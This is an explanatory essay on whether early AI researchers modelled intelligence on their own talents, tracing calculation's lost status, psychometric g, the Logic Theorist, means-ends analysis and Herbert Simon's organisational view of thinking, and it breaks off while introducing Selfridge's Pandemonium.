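# How AI researchers' views of themselves shaped the idea of intelligence in AI risk arguments

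## What does it mean to say researchers modelled intelligence on themselves?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, so anyone working on it needs some view of what intelligence is. Many founders of the field, which got its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, put logic, chess and mathematics at the centre. Critics have since said that these researchers were describing themselves, because they treated the abilities they admired in one another as the core of intelligence in general. Some critics add that later arguments about the dangers of AI relied on the same view of intelligence. If so, the researchers' self-conception, meaning their beliefs about what makes them able and their work valuable, helped shape warnings about machines that outthink humanity.

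### How calculation lost its standing

Ideas about which mental work takes intelligence have changed before, and arithmetic is the clearest case. In the 18th century, people saw a child who could multiply long numbers in their head as a future mathematician, and they told stories of this early talent about Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère. By the late 19th century, people with the same talent were performing in vaudeville. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2018), by the historian Lorraine Daston, traces the change through the offices and observatories where people did sums for a living.

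In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to compute about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. Prony had read Adam Smith on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight people with training in analysis turned these into numerical steps. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did the additions and subtractions, doing everything twice to catch errors. Although they had no machine more complicated than a quill pen, Prony called the method "purely mechanical", and noted that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of most limited intelligence. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating engines, often repeated that remark. He reasoned that if mindless people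 could do the sums reliably, a machine could do them too.

The evidence on low pay comes from later employers. At the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, teenage boys worked as "computers" on the lowest wages. The job wasn't a dead end for all of them. Edwin Dunkin, who started there at seventeen in 1838, later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2020), Daston said that astronomers at Oxford and Harvard later recruited the first generation of women graduates to calculate for half of men's wages.

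The work remained hard even as it became cheap. An efficiency-obsessed accounting chief at a French railway thought punch-card operators could manage at most six and a half hours a day, for no more than fourteen consecutive days each month. Psychologists of the period regarded the ability to concentrate on a tedious task as the essence of the will, yet almost nobody took the operators' concentration as a sign of intellect. Daston (2018), reviewing Matthew Jones's history of calculating machines, likewise reports that once machines could calculate, calculation "ceased thereby to count as intelligence".

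The history shows that a mental skill can lose much of its status while remaining as demanding as before. Cheap labour and reliable machines arrived over the same long period, and the history does not cleanly separate their effects or show that anyone's vanity drove the change.

### A word that describes and praises

What counts as intelligence could shrink and grow like this because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that is "both evaluative and descriptive" (quoted in Cave, 2020, *The Problem with Intelligence*). Calling a person intelligent describes how they learn or reason, and also commends it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, compare intelligence with health and well-being, and argue that anyone who defines or measures such a thing has to make value choices about what it includes. A definition of intelligence that leaves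 out nursing, or calming an angry meeting, reflects somebody's choice rather than a factual error like a wrong boiling point.

An argument can easily start with a broad sense of "intelligence" and finish with a narrow one. Cave cites a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists called everything civilisation has to offer "a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that people in the 18th century would have ranked industriousness and frugality higher. The scientists' claim is hard to dispute if intelligence covers whatever minds contribute to anything, but much more doubtful if it means skill at reasoning.

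Psychologists have a more technical notion, general intelligence, or g. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To extract g, a researcher standardises the scores, computes the correlation between every pair of tests, and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The variance captured by that sum is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, λ₁. With K tests the eigenvalues add up to K, so g accounts for a share λ₁/K of the variance. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this share is typically 40 to 60% for human test batteries.

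This finding is about differences between people, and it doesn't establish whether one underlying power produces them. Krakauer uses "psychometric" g for the pattern of differences and "psychological" g for the supposed power. Psychologists have known of a rival explanation since 1916. If every test draws on many small mental processes, and the tests share some of them, the same correlations appear without any single cause. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the general point that factor analysis, the family of methods behind g, cannot rule out such alternatives by itself.

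Krakauer also tried the method on machines, treating 19 language models as the test-takers and five standard AI benchmarks as the tests. The first component explained 90% of the variance, though much of that may only reflect later models being better at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024, when specialised reasoning models appeared. Krakauer concedes that four models are far too few to settle anything, but the result is a reason not to assume that abilities cluster in machines the way they do in people.

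Most people who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) mean an AI that can do most of what human minds can do, which is a looser idea than the g in a machine that the name suggests. Definitions vary widely. OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system matches a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, working memory and hearing. They leave out motor skills and the pooled knowledge of many experts. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. One system could easily pass some of these tests and fail others. The definition was still unsettled in June 2026, when *Definitional alignment before capability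 alignment* proposed a framework for judging between the competing families of definition.

In writing on AI risk, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a given harm. For example, an attacker could ask an AI to find a flaw in a hospital's software, then use the flaw to lock the patient records, which would stop the wards from working.

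### The problem-solver model in three parts

Critics say the founders saw intelligence as one mind solving well-defined problems by manipulating symbols. This view, which we can call the problem-solver model, combines three ideas, and people who attack or defend it are often considering only one of them.

The model is solitary, in that intelligence belongs to a single mind, and other people, tools and institutions are at most its surroundings. It is symbolic, in that the mind applies explicit rules to symbols such as logical formulas or chess positions. It is also a model of problem-solving in a strict sense, in that the goal is clear at the start and someone can check whether the answer is right. An early chess program fits all three descriptions, because it is a single program that follows rules written out by a programmer, and the rules of chess define exactly what counts as checkmate.

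Other cases fit only partly. Prony's logarithm workshop had explicit rules and checkable answers, but the ability to produce the tables was spread across some eighty or ninety people and the paper they worked on, and no single worker did the whole job. A neural network that learns chess by playing against itself is one system with a clear goal, but no programmer wrote its strategy, which is stored in millions of numerical weights. A judge working alone from a statute applies explicit rules, but often to a question on which equally competent judges disagree, with no independent way to check the answer.

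The parts can be true or false separately, so evidence against one may not count against the others. Symbolic AI, which builds systems out of explicit symbols and rules, dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s and then lost ground to neural networks. That history counts against the symbolic part as a way to build AI, but it is little evidence about whether intelligence is solitary. An argument that a single powerful AI might pursue a goal harmful to people could apply unchanged to a symbolic system or a neural network.

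### Three claims in one sentence

"Researchers modelled intelligence on themselves" is also several claims at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The causal claim is that the founders' self-conception led them to choose the problem-solver model. Good evidence would include letters, memoirs or interviews in which researchers explain that they picked chess or theorem-proving because clever people like themselves did these things. Comparisons would also help, ideally between groups with similar machines but different ideas of their own talents. A match between what researchers were good at and what they studied is weak evidence, because other causes could also produce it. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a simpler explanation: early computers could barely sense the world or act on it, so researchers turned to subjects that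 needed neither. In the early 1960s, anyone who wanted a computer to process a photograph had to print it, fix the print to a rotating drum and scan it point by point with a single light sensor. If the equipment would have pushed any group towards games and logic, the founders' self-regard explains less of their choice. It might still explain why some researchers took a convenient starting point for the essence of the subject.

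The transmission claim is that the model passed from early AI into arguments about AI risk. The evidence for this consists of citations, definitions that one author took from another, and links between teachers and students. Similar wording can also suggest a connection. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a 2022 statement in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its aim as "more general and capable problem-solving systems, known as artificial general intelligence". The quotation shows that a leading laboratory was still using this vocabulary, but not where the laboratory got it. Two groups can also arrive at similar ideas from a common source, such as economics or mathematical logic.

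The dependence claim is that conclusions about danger depend on the problem-solver model. Archival evidence cannot settle this claim, but it can be tested by writing out the threat model step by step, removing one part of the problem-solver model (for example, by letting the ability belong to a group or the goal be vague), and checking whether the harm still follows. In the hospital example, the harm still follows if the flaw-finder is a team of programs with a human coordinator. A scenario in which one machine outgrows every rival might depend more on the problem-solver model.

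Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The founders may have been as self-regarding as their harshest critics say, but an argument about AI danger may have developed without their influence. Or they may have chosen chess only because the hardware allowed it, and a modern argument may still fail because it assumes a solitary mind.

### What a biased origin can prove

Even if the causal claim is true, it doesn't follow that the problem-solver model is false. Drawing that conclusion would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true solely by where it came from. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and tobacco companies later used that history against smoking bans. The history is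 irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

Origins do matter where such evidence is missing. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that if a reliable process produced a belief, that is a reason to think the belief is true. A belief produced by a haphazard process, such as consulting a magic eight-ball, may be unjustified but could still be true, since even an eight-ball is sometimes right. To argue from a belief's origin that it is false, one would have to show that the process tends to produce false beliefs, which is rarely possible. Similarly, if researchers would have settled on a model whether or not it was true, the fact that they settled on it does not change the probability that it is true.

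Boudry thinks the traditional label makes people too quick to dismiss a belief's origins as irrelevant. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking his suspicion seriously. Klement can agree with most of this. The friend's word was the only evidence, so without it the claim is only as likely as it was before he spoke, and the CIA is unlikely to be tapping most people's phones.

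The sensible response to a suspect origin, then, is to check which premises have independent support. Intelligence testing has an ugly history of ranking races, classes and sexes, but Cave, who recounts that history at length, says it "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". Researchers have repeatedly found positive correlations between mental tests, in many populations and with independently built batteries, so the early testers' motives no longer bear on that finding. The claim that these correlations reflect a single inner power lacks comparable support, and the history is a good reason to re-examine it. The problem-solver model is also only partly supported. Programs built on explicit rules did prove theorems and win at chess, whatever their makers thought of themselves. The idea that the rest of thought works the same way was an extrapolation, and a researcher proud of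 being good at theorem-proving and chess would have had little reason to question it.

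## Why did the founders of AI start with logic and chess?

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave AI its name and set out a plan to bring ten men together for two months in the summer of 1956. Its seven topics include neither chess nor theorem-proving. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth College, and Marvin Minsky was a Harvard fellow in mathematics and neurology. Their colleagues were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM and had helped design its 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages.

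The founders of AI conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The conjecture doesn't specify the kind of machine, so a network of artificial neurons could satisfy it just as well as a list of logical rules could.

Two of the topics fit the problem-solver model closely. On language, McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. On the theory of calculation, they called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid, and noted that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient.

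Other topics in the proposal fit badly or not at all. The proposers wanted to know how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, and Rochester had simulated such nets on computers. The proposers also hoped to describe how a machine could form abstractions from sensory data. They suggested that creative thinking might differ from merely competent thinking by some randomness, guided by intuition, and they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. The proposal was much broader than the research that soon dominated the field.

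### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had not signed the proposal, did much to narrow its scope. Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had become known for studying how administrators make decisions. With Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems, and brought their results to Dartmouth in 1956.

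The theorems came from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. That chapter deals with statements built from "not", "or" and "implies". The program started with a few axioms and any theorems it could take as already proved. It then worked backward from the theorem it had to prove, looking for a statement that would be enough to prove it.

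The simplest method was substitution. The program replaced every occurrence of a letter in an axiom with some expression, then checked whether the result matched the target. Suppose the target is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a statement implying its own negation is false. Replacing A with not-p in the axiom "(A or A) implies A" gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "X implies Y" as "not-X or Y", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p implies not-p". This produces the target and completes the proof.

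Chaining joins two implications. To prove "p implies p", we can start from the axiom "A implies (B or A)" and replace both letters with p, which gives "p implies (p or p)". The axiom from the previous example gives "(p or p) implies p", so chaining the two completes the proof.

Detachment replaces the target with a different problem. If "X implies Y" is known, proving X is enough to prove Y. For example, the target might be "p or not-p", the law that every statement is either true or false. Substituting not-p for A and p for B in the axiom "(A or B) implies (B or A)" gives "(not-p or p) implies (p or not-p)". The new problem is to prove "not-p or p", which by definition is the same as "p implies p", just proved by chaining.

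The program tried substitution first. If that failed, it used detachment and then chaining to generate new subproblems, and tried substitution on each. It put subproblems it could not solve at once on a list for later. It also skipped axioms whose structure looked too different from the target's, which saved time but could make it miss a proof. Programmers call such rules of thumb heuristics. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) described them as partial knowledge that may help to find a solution but cannot guarantee one.

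The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It failed on most of the other 14 because it ran out of time or memory. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported a program that proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in a few minutes, by making better use of what logicians already knew. Newell recalled that defenders of the Logic Theorist replied that they wanted to find out how people would solve such problems. On that defence, the program's value depended on how closely it resembled human thinking, and therefore on which humans its makers studied.

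### From students thinking aloud to a theory of all minds

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) says that a theory of problem solving should not only reach the right answers but also explain which processes a person uses and predict the incidental things that happen along the way. To collect evidence about these, Newell and Simon asked people to talk continuously while working on problems, and recorded what they said. They called the transcript a protocol. Newell begins his list of his main lines of work with the detailed analysis of protocols, in an autobiographical summary quoted in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of his research.

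In a 1961 article in *Science*, Newell and Simon described one of these sessions. An engineering student at an American college stood before a blackboard with two strings of symbols on it. He or she had to turn one string into the other using twelve permitted rules, and did not know this was an exercise in logic. In words, the starting string was "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", and the target was "not (not-Q and P)".

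R appears in the starting string but not in the target, so it must be removed. One solution is to rewrite "R implies not-P" as "P implies not-R". Combining this with "not-R implies Q" gives "P implies Q", and a few more rules turn that into the target. The student talked about such differences between the two strings and which rule might remove them.

Newell, Shaw and Simon built the General Problem Solver around the same procedure, which they called means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an operation that tends to reduce that type of difference. If the operation could not be applied yet, making it applicable became a new goal. Their example was a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The school is some distance away, and a car would reduce that distance, but the car won't start. It needs a battery,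 so the parent now needs a repair shop.

They compared the program's steps, in order, with the student's transcript, and much of it matched. But the student also looked back and said that an earlier rule should have been applied to only one side of the expression, and the program had no way to reconsider a past step like that. The program was also less general than its name suggests. For every new kind of problem, a person had to supply the possible states, the permitted operations and a table showing which operations reduced which differences before the program could start searching.

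In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam, a scholar of gender and technology, objected to the choice of experimental subjects. As far as the published record shows, the subjects were mostly young, male, technically educated students at American colleges. Adam argued that how such people solve artificial puzzles cannot stand for human thinking in general. Newell and Simon had partly conceded this in *Human Problem Solving* (1972), where they limited their study to intelligent adults in their own culture working on short, moderately difficult symbolic problems.

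Newell and Simon dropped those limits four years later. In a lecture published in 1976, after they had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores structures made of symbols and can create, copy, change and destroy them. They claimed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

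Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis. They cited working programs as evidence for sufficiency and relied heavily on studies of human problem solvers for necessity, so Adam's objection weakens the necessity claim most. Studying a wider range of people would only have partly solved the problem, because the puzzles were given as symbols with rules, and anyone who solved them had to manipulate symbols. Thinking aloud also captures only the steps a person can put into words, and people can say almost nothing about how they recognise a friend across the street.

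### The case that they chose what they admired

Rodney Brooks made the best-known version of the charge in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). He wrote that early AI researchers treated intelligence as "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, proving theorems and difficult algebra, and did not count what a child of four or five does without effort, like telling a coffee cup from a chair. Brooks was a rival who joined the field two decades after Dartmouth and had spent years building robots on the opposite principle, so his remark carries less weight than the founders' own testimony would.

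Minsky came closer to such testimony in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where he suggested that "intelligence" means little more than "the complex of performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". This fits the history of calculation. But Minsky was explaining how people use the word, and did not say that respect had guided anyone's choice of research topic.

More direct evidence comes from Newell, who recalled that most early researchers trying to make machines intelligent by imitating people relied on "casual observation and casual introspection". Only a few, usually those with a strong interest in psychology, examined experimental data. If that is right, many researchers did use themselves as the model, by noticing how they thought and programming something like it. They may have done so for convenience, since their own minds were always available to study.

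Historians have found a similar habit among psychologists of the period. Behaviourists had described people as organisms that respond to their surroundings. In *The reflexivity of cognitive science*, Jamie Cohen-Cole (2005) traces how the psychologists who displaced them came to describe people as active, creative thinkers. These psychologists drew on ideals of democratic citizenship and philosophers' accounts of good scientific thinking, and so turned a standard for thinking well into a description of how people normally think. A chapter of Cohen-Cole's later book *The Open Mind* is titled "Scientists as the Model of Human Nature".

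This is good evidence that researchers in a neighbouring field turned their view of themselves into a theory of the mind. But these psychologists prized open-mindedness, flexibility and creativity, and it isn't obvious why anyone who admired those virtues would begin with *Principia Mathematica*. According to the conference paper *Rationality, American Politics, and the Science of Human Nature*, cognitive scientists also abandoned this flattering picture after political attacks from left and right, and began to stress that people are naturally irrational.

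It is harder to establish what the founders of AI themselves admired. The writer Pamela McCorduck knew Newell well, and her memoir chapter *Allen Newell* describes a man who honoured work above everything else and could be dismissive of people who did not. It shows that he had a strong sense of who he was, but his devotion to science could just as easily have led him to study vision or language instead of logic and chess.

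Chess offers clearer evidence, because its admirers said what they thought it represented. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a machine able to play chess well would seem to have reached the heart of human thought. By the mid-1960s researchers were calling chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap and multiplies quickly. The historian Nathan Ensmenger examines the effects of that choice in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). Geneticists who adopted the fruit fly ended up asking questions they could answer by studying fruit flies. Similarly, computer chess came to reward programs that searched enormous numbers of positions, which made them stronger players but revealed little about how people choose a move.

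Ensmenger's history shows how a choice of task can shape a field, whatever the reason for the choice. But the 1958 remark shows that three leading researchers regarded chess as more than a convenient exercise. According to an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Western societies have traditionally treated chess as the height of intellectual skill. The founders may therefore have absorbed a common opinion instead of generalising from their own talents.

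The Computer History Museum in California makes a similar but broader argument, tracing the founders' idea of intelligence to a philosophical tradition going back to Aristotle. The museum calls this tradition masculine-gendered and Eurocentric, and says it ranks logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social abilities. In its account, the founders concluded that logic must be the basis of intelligence because reason was supposed to separate people from animals.

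Newell disagreed with that last step. He held that logicians had stopped treating logic as a description of thought by about 1910, and that it did not enter AI "as the logic of thought". Engineers used it to design circuits, and programmers used it as a source of problems. The Logic Theorist partly supports his view, because it proved theorems in logic but searched for proofs using fallible shortcuts. McCarthy fits the museum's account better. From 1959 he argued for using logical formulas to represent the everyday knowledge an intelligent machine would need.

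### Small computers, clear scores and paying sponsors

Alan Turing gave a more practical reason for starting with games and mathematics. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he considered building a whole artificial person, with television cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, and wheels. It would have to roam the countryside to learn about the world, and he thought it would be enormous and a danger to the public. He proposed starting instead with a brain that had almost no body, and listed five things it might do: play games such as chess, learn languages, translate them, break codes and do mathematics.

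Turing judged these five fields by how much contact with the outside world they required. Games and codebreaking needed very little, since a chess machine, for example, only had to distinguish the positions on a special board and announce its moves. Mathematics was also suitable, preferably in branches that don't rely on diagrams. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five because it was the most human, but he set it aside because it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.

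Turing passed over the ability he ranked highest and recommended others because they were feasible, which is strong evidence against a simple version of the charge. His view of himself may still have influenced the list. He was a mathematician who had spent the war breaking codes, and codebreaking is an unusual choice for one of five examples of intelligence. Turing's report also went unpublished for two decades, so although it is evidence of his own reasoning, we can't assume it guided the Americans.

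The American founders blamed their equipment less. McCarthy and colleagues admitted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs. Newell later gave hardware more credit, and suggested that serious AI began as soon as computers had about four thousand words of fast memory. A list of axioms fits into a memory of that size far more easily than a collection of photographs. Limits on memory and sensors explain well why researchers avoided robots, but they explain less well why researchers chose chess over, say, a simplified conversation between a shopkeeper and a customer.

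Clear scoring helps to fill that gap. A proof is either valid or not, and a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, whereas two judges might disagree about whether a conversation went well. Newell thought a machine could demonstrate intelligence only by accomplishing tasks of increasing difficulty. On that view, a task without a measure of difficulty is nearly useless. Chess later became even more attractive because, as Dr. Dobb's points out, every tournament player has a numerical rating that can also track a machine's progress. Rating systems spread mainly after the first proposals for chess programs, so they explain why researchers stayed with chess better than why they took it up.

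Ease of scoring cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it is also easy to count how many handwritten letters a machine identifies correctly. Newell's list of the major early programs includes theorem-proving, chess, checkers, the analogy questions found in IQ tests, and balancing the work on an assembly line. These tasks all have checkable answers, but educated adults also find them hard. The founders did not choose only prestigious pastimes, since the list includes assembly lines, which were a natural subject for Simon because he had studied organisations.

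Sponsors' interests explain why early AI research was funded better than why it focused on logic and chess. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Dartmouth workshop $7,500, a little over half of what the organisers had requested. The Air Force supported RAND, where Newell had worked on a simulated air-defence centre. For that study, he and Shaw made a calculator print imitation radar maps, which showed them that computers could handle more than numbers. In the same decade, US agencies funded work on machines that could translate Russian and recognise patterns, which had more obvious military uses than chess.

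There is some evidence that the people who controlled computers and funding discouraged work on games. McCarthy believed he got the comparison of chess to drosophila from Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician, who may have used it when physicists complained about the computer time he was spending on a chess match. Newell recalled that by the 1970s the main US government sponsor of AI was pressing researchers to produce practical results, and attention moved from small artificial puzzles to tasks such as medical diagnosis.

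### What Newell called a myth

In his 1983 essay, Newell rejected as a "myth" the belief that higher reasoning is relatively easy to automate, while abilities that people share with animals, such as recognition, are very hard. Others soon made that contrast famous as Moravec's paradox. Newell said a corollary of the myth was that work on recognition dealt with the foundation of intelligence, while work on problem-solving was an add-on. He did not deny that researchers had chosen tasks they respected, though the word "myth" can make the passage look like a denial.

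Newell's sentence before the word "myth" supports the critics. He wrote that to the AI community, the "intellectual depth" of pattern recognition tasks seemed relatively trivial compared with games, puzzles and theorems. He warned readers that he was a partisan in these disputes, but he had no obvious motive to invent a detail that made his own side look dismissive.

His essay also describes two groups with similar machines but different ideas of what mattered, which is close to the comparison that would test the causal claim. Until the early 1960s, people who worked on problem-solving and people who worked on pattern recognition went to the same conferences and knew one another's research. Both groups wanted to mechanise intelligence, but they chose different tasks. The limits of 1950s computers cannot fully explain this difference, because both groups faced them.

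Newell gave a technical explanation. The recognition researchers described systems with continuous quantities, such as the strength of a signal, while the problem-solving researchers used programs and symbols. Each group took up the tasks that best suited its methods. Newell also suspected that scientists often adopt an approach first and find reasons for it afterwards, so that "what starts as rationalization ends up as analysis". The low opinion of pattern recognition may have formed in the same way. The founders may have chosen symbols because they already admired theorem-proving, or come to admire it because their programs could do it.

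## What other models of intelligence did early AI have?

Several founders of AI explained intelligence as the work of many simple parts. One of them, Herbert Simon, had studied offices for years before he used a computer. Their work is the best evidence against the view that the field began by modeling intelligence on a lone reasoner. Even the Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program that Newell and Simon took to Dartmouth, was first run by a roomful of people who carried out its steps by hand.

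### A computer made of relatives and students

One evening in January 1956, Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students in the business school building at Carnegie. He and Newell had written out the program in English on index cards. Some cards held a subroutine, which is a short procedure that does one job for the rest of the program. Others held part of the memory, such as the axioms of logic. Each person took a card, and when the person holding the routine one level up called on them, they carried out the card's instructions or supplied its contents. The children were nine, eleven and thirteen, and could take part without knowing what a theorem was. The group proved the theorems that Newell and Simon set.

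The statistician Cosma Shalizi reproduces Simon's account of the evening in a note, *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and files it under both artificial intelligence and collective cognition. "Collective cognition" fits because no single person in the room found the proofs. Later researchers called this distributed cognition, meaning thinking done by a system of people, tools and procedures rather than by one person.

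Simon's comment makes the evening look less like collective intelligence. He wrote that the players were as little responsible for their actions as the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*. There, Socrates leads the uneducated boy to a result in geometry by asking him a series of questions. Simon evidently thought that the intelligence lay in the procedure and that the players just followed it, much as Prony had thought of the people who computed his logarithms. The players didn't pool what they knew or correct one another, and only one routine was in control at a time.

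The procedure could also run on different kinds of hardware. In *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), Newell and Simon said they were concerned with specifying the system rather than getting it to run on a computer. Shaw later got it running on one at RAND in California. Because a family with index cards could run the same program as that computer, nothing in the program required a single mind.

### What Simon learned from offices

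Simon trained as a political scientist. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Herbert A. Simon*, he was studying the limits of human rationality, especially in organisations, before he had any contact with computers. He and Newell preferred to call their new field "complex information processing", a name that could describe the work of an office as well as a mind.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon traced his ideas to a study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly, and their heads seemed to agree on the aims but argued constantly about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have compared what a little more money would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody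 could measure the results and because they had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

Simon concluded that people rarely know all their options, can't work out all the consequences, and have no single scale on which to compare them. He called this condition bounded rationality. People can cope by setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, can't wait for every possible offer, but can decide on an acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers it. People also replace vague goals with narrower ones they can measure, and divide decisions among specialists.

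On this view, organisations exist largely because individuals can't think well enough alone. Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* lists five ways organisations shape their members' decisions: they divide up the work, set standard practices, pass decisions down through lines of authority, provide channels of communication, and train people. *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2007) quotes the book's conclusion that "a single, isolated individual" cannot reach any high degree of rationality. Simon, a founder of AI, had therefore rejected the model of the lone reasoner in print nine years before the Logic Theorist.

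In *Defining the Computer*, the historian Hunter Heyck (2008) argues that Simon regarded the computer, the organisation and the individual mind as three kinds of information processor. Heyck writes that Simon saw all three as "both organisms and bureaucracies". The Logic Theorist looks like a small bureaucracy in that it accepted a proof without checking for a shorter one, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and ran its routines in a hierarchy.

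Simon made this connection himself, though the resemblance alone could be a coincidence, since most large programs have routines that call other routines. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he said that the habit he had noticed in Milwaukee, of judging decisions by a narrower goal, appears as often in individuals as in organisations, and that cognitive psychologists were now studying it as the problem of how people represent a task. He may by then have wanted his two careers to look like one, but Jonnie Penn's thesis *Inventing Intelligence* (2020) supports his account. It studies Simon's early work and finds that his research on simulating thought continued ideas from management science.

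The borrowing also went from computing to business. Heukelom quotes Simon describing business firms as "vast, distributed computers" whose separate parts make many of the final choices. For Simon, therefore, a firm could also be a thinking system. He kept the problem-solver model's idea that thinking is symbolic, but not its idea that a thinker works alone.

The essay *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) finds Simon surprisingly confident that organisations are rational, and cites the failures of Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US government's disaster agency as evidence against this. Heukelom adds that cognitive scientists have since abandoned the idea that the brain works as this kind of hierarchy. Simon may have been wrong about both organisations and brains, but that would not mean he had treated his own reasoning as a model of all thought, as a logician might.

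Herbert Simon's case weakens the claim that the founders modelled intelligence on themselves, because he got much of his theory by watching city officials. The theory didn't describe how he usually wrote, either, since by Heukelom's count he wrote 456 of his 684 publications alone. But the choice of task does seem to reflect his background. In a passage quoted in History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, Simon recalled that they used *Principia Mathematica* mainly because he happened to own a copy. He said the exact task was unimportant as long as it showed a computer finding solutions by humanlike shortcuts. Even so, few city officials would have had that book to hand. Simon had studied symbolic logic under the logician Rudolf Carnap at the University of Chicago.

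Some historians want to go further and treat management as AI's main ancestor. In *Histories of artificial intelligence*, Ali, Dick and colleagues (2023) introduce studies from several countries and report that the contributors emphasised managerial techniques over logical ones more often than the editors had expected. The collection grew out of a seminar on themes such as hidden labour and injustice, which probably attracted scholars already interested in control. It therefore supports including management in AI's history, but is weaker evidence that management mattered more than logic.

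### Turing's third kind of search

Turing gave other people a larger role than Simon did. His 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, recommended games and codebreaking as first tasks for a machine. It also suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and described three kinds: the brain's search for ideas with particular properties, such as a valid proof; the evolutionary search for combinations of genes that survive; and what Turing called "cultural search".

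Turing wrote that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". He thought people must absorb the techniques of others for roughly their first twenty years, after which they may make a few discoveries of their own and pass them on. He concluded that the human community as a whole, rather than any individual, carries out the search for new techniques. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, also treated progress as the work of a whole research community in his 1985 model of AI's growth.

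The passage claims that people learn from others and, more radically, that the community does the searching. A person could learn everything from others and still do the important thinking alone, as a student does in an exam, but if the community does the searching, the individual is only one of the places where it happens. Turing didn't build anything on this second idea. In the report, he experimented with a single machine, simulated on paper, which he tried to train with signals standing for pleasure and pain. The passage also can't have done much to shape the field's first decade, because the report was still unpublished.

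### Shouting demons and unthinking agents

Oliver Selfridge, who had been at Dartmouth, worked on pattern recognition at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In *Pandemonium* (1959), he imagined a machine as a crowd of "demons" that all work at the same time, each doing one small job. The machine had no chain of command of the sort that Simon's family had acted out.

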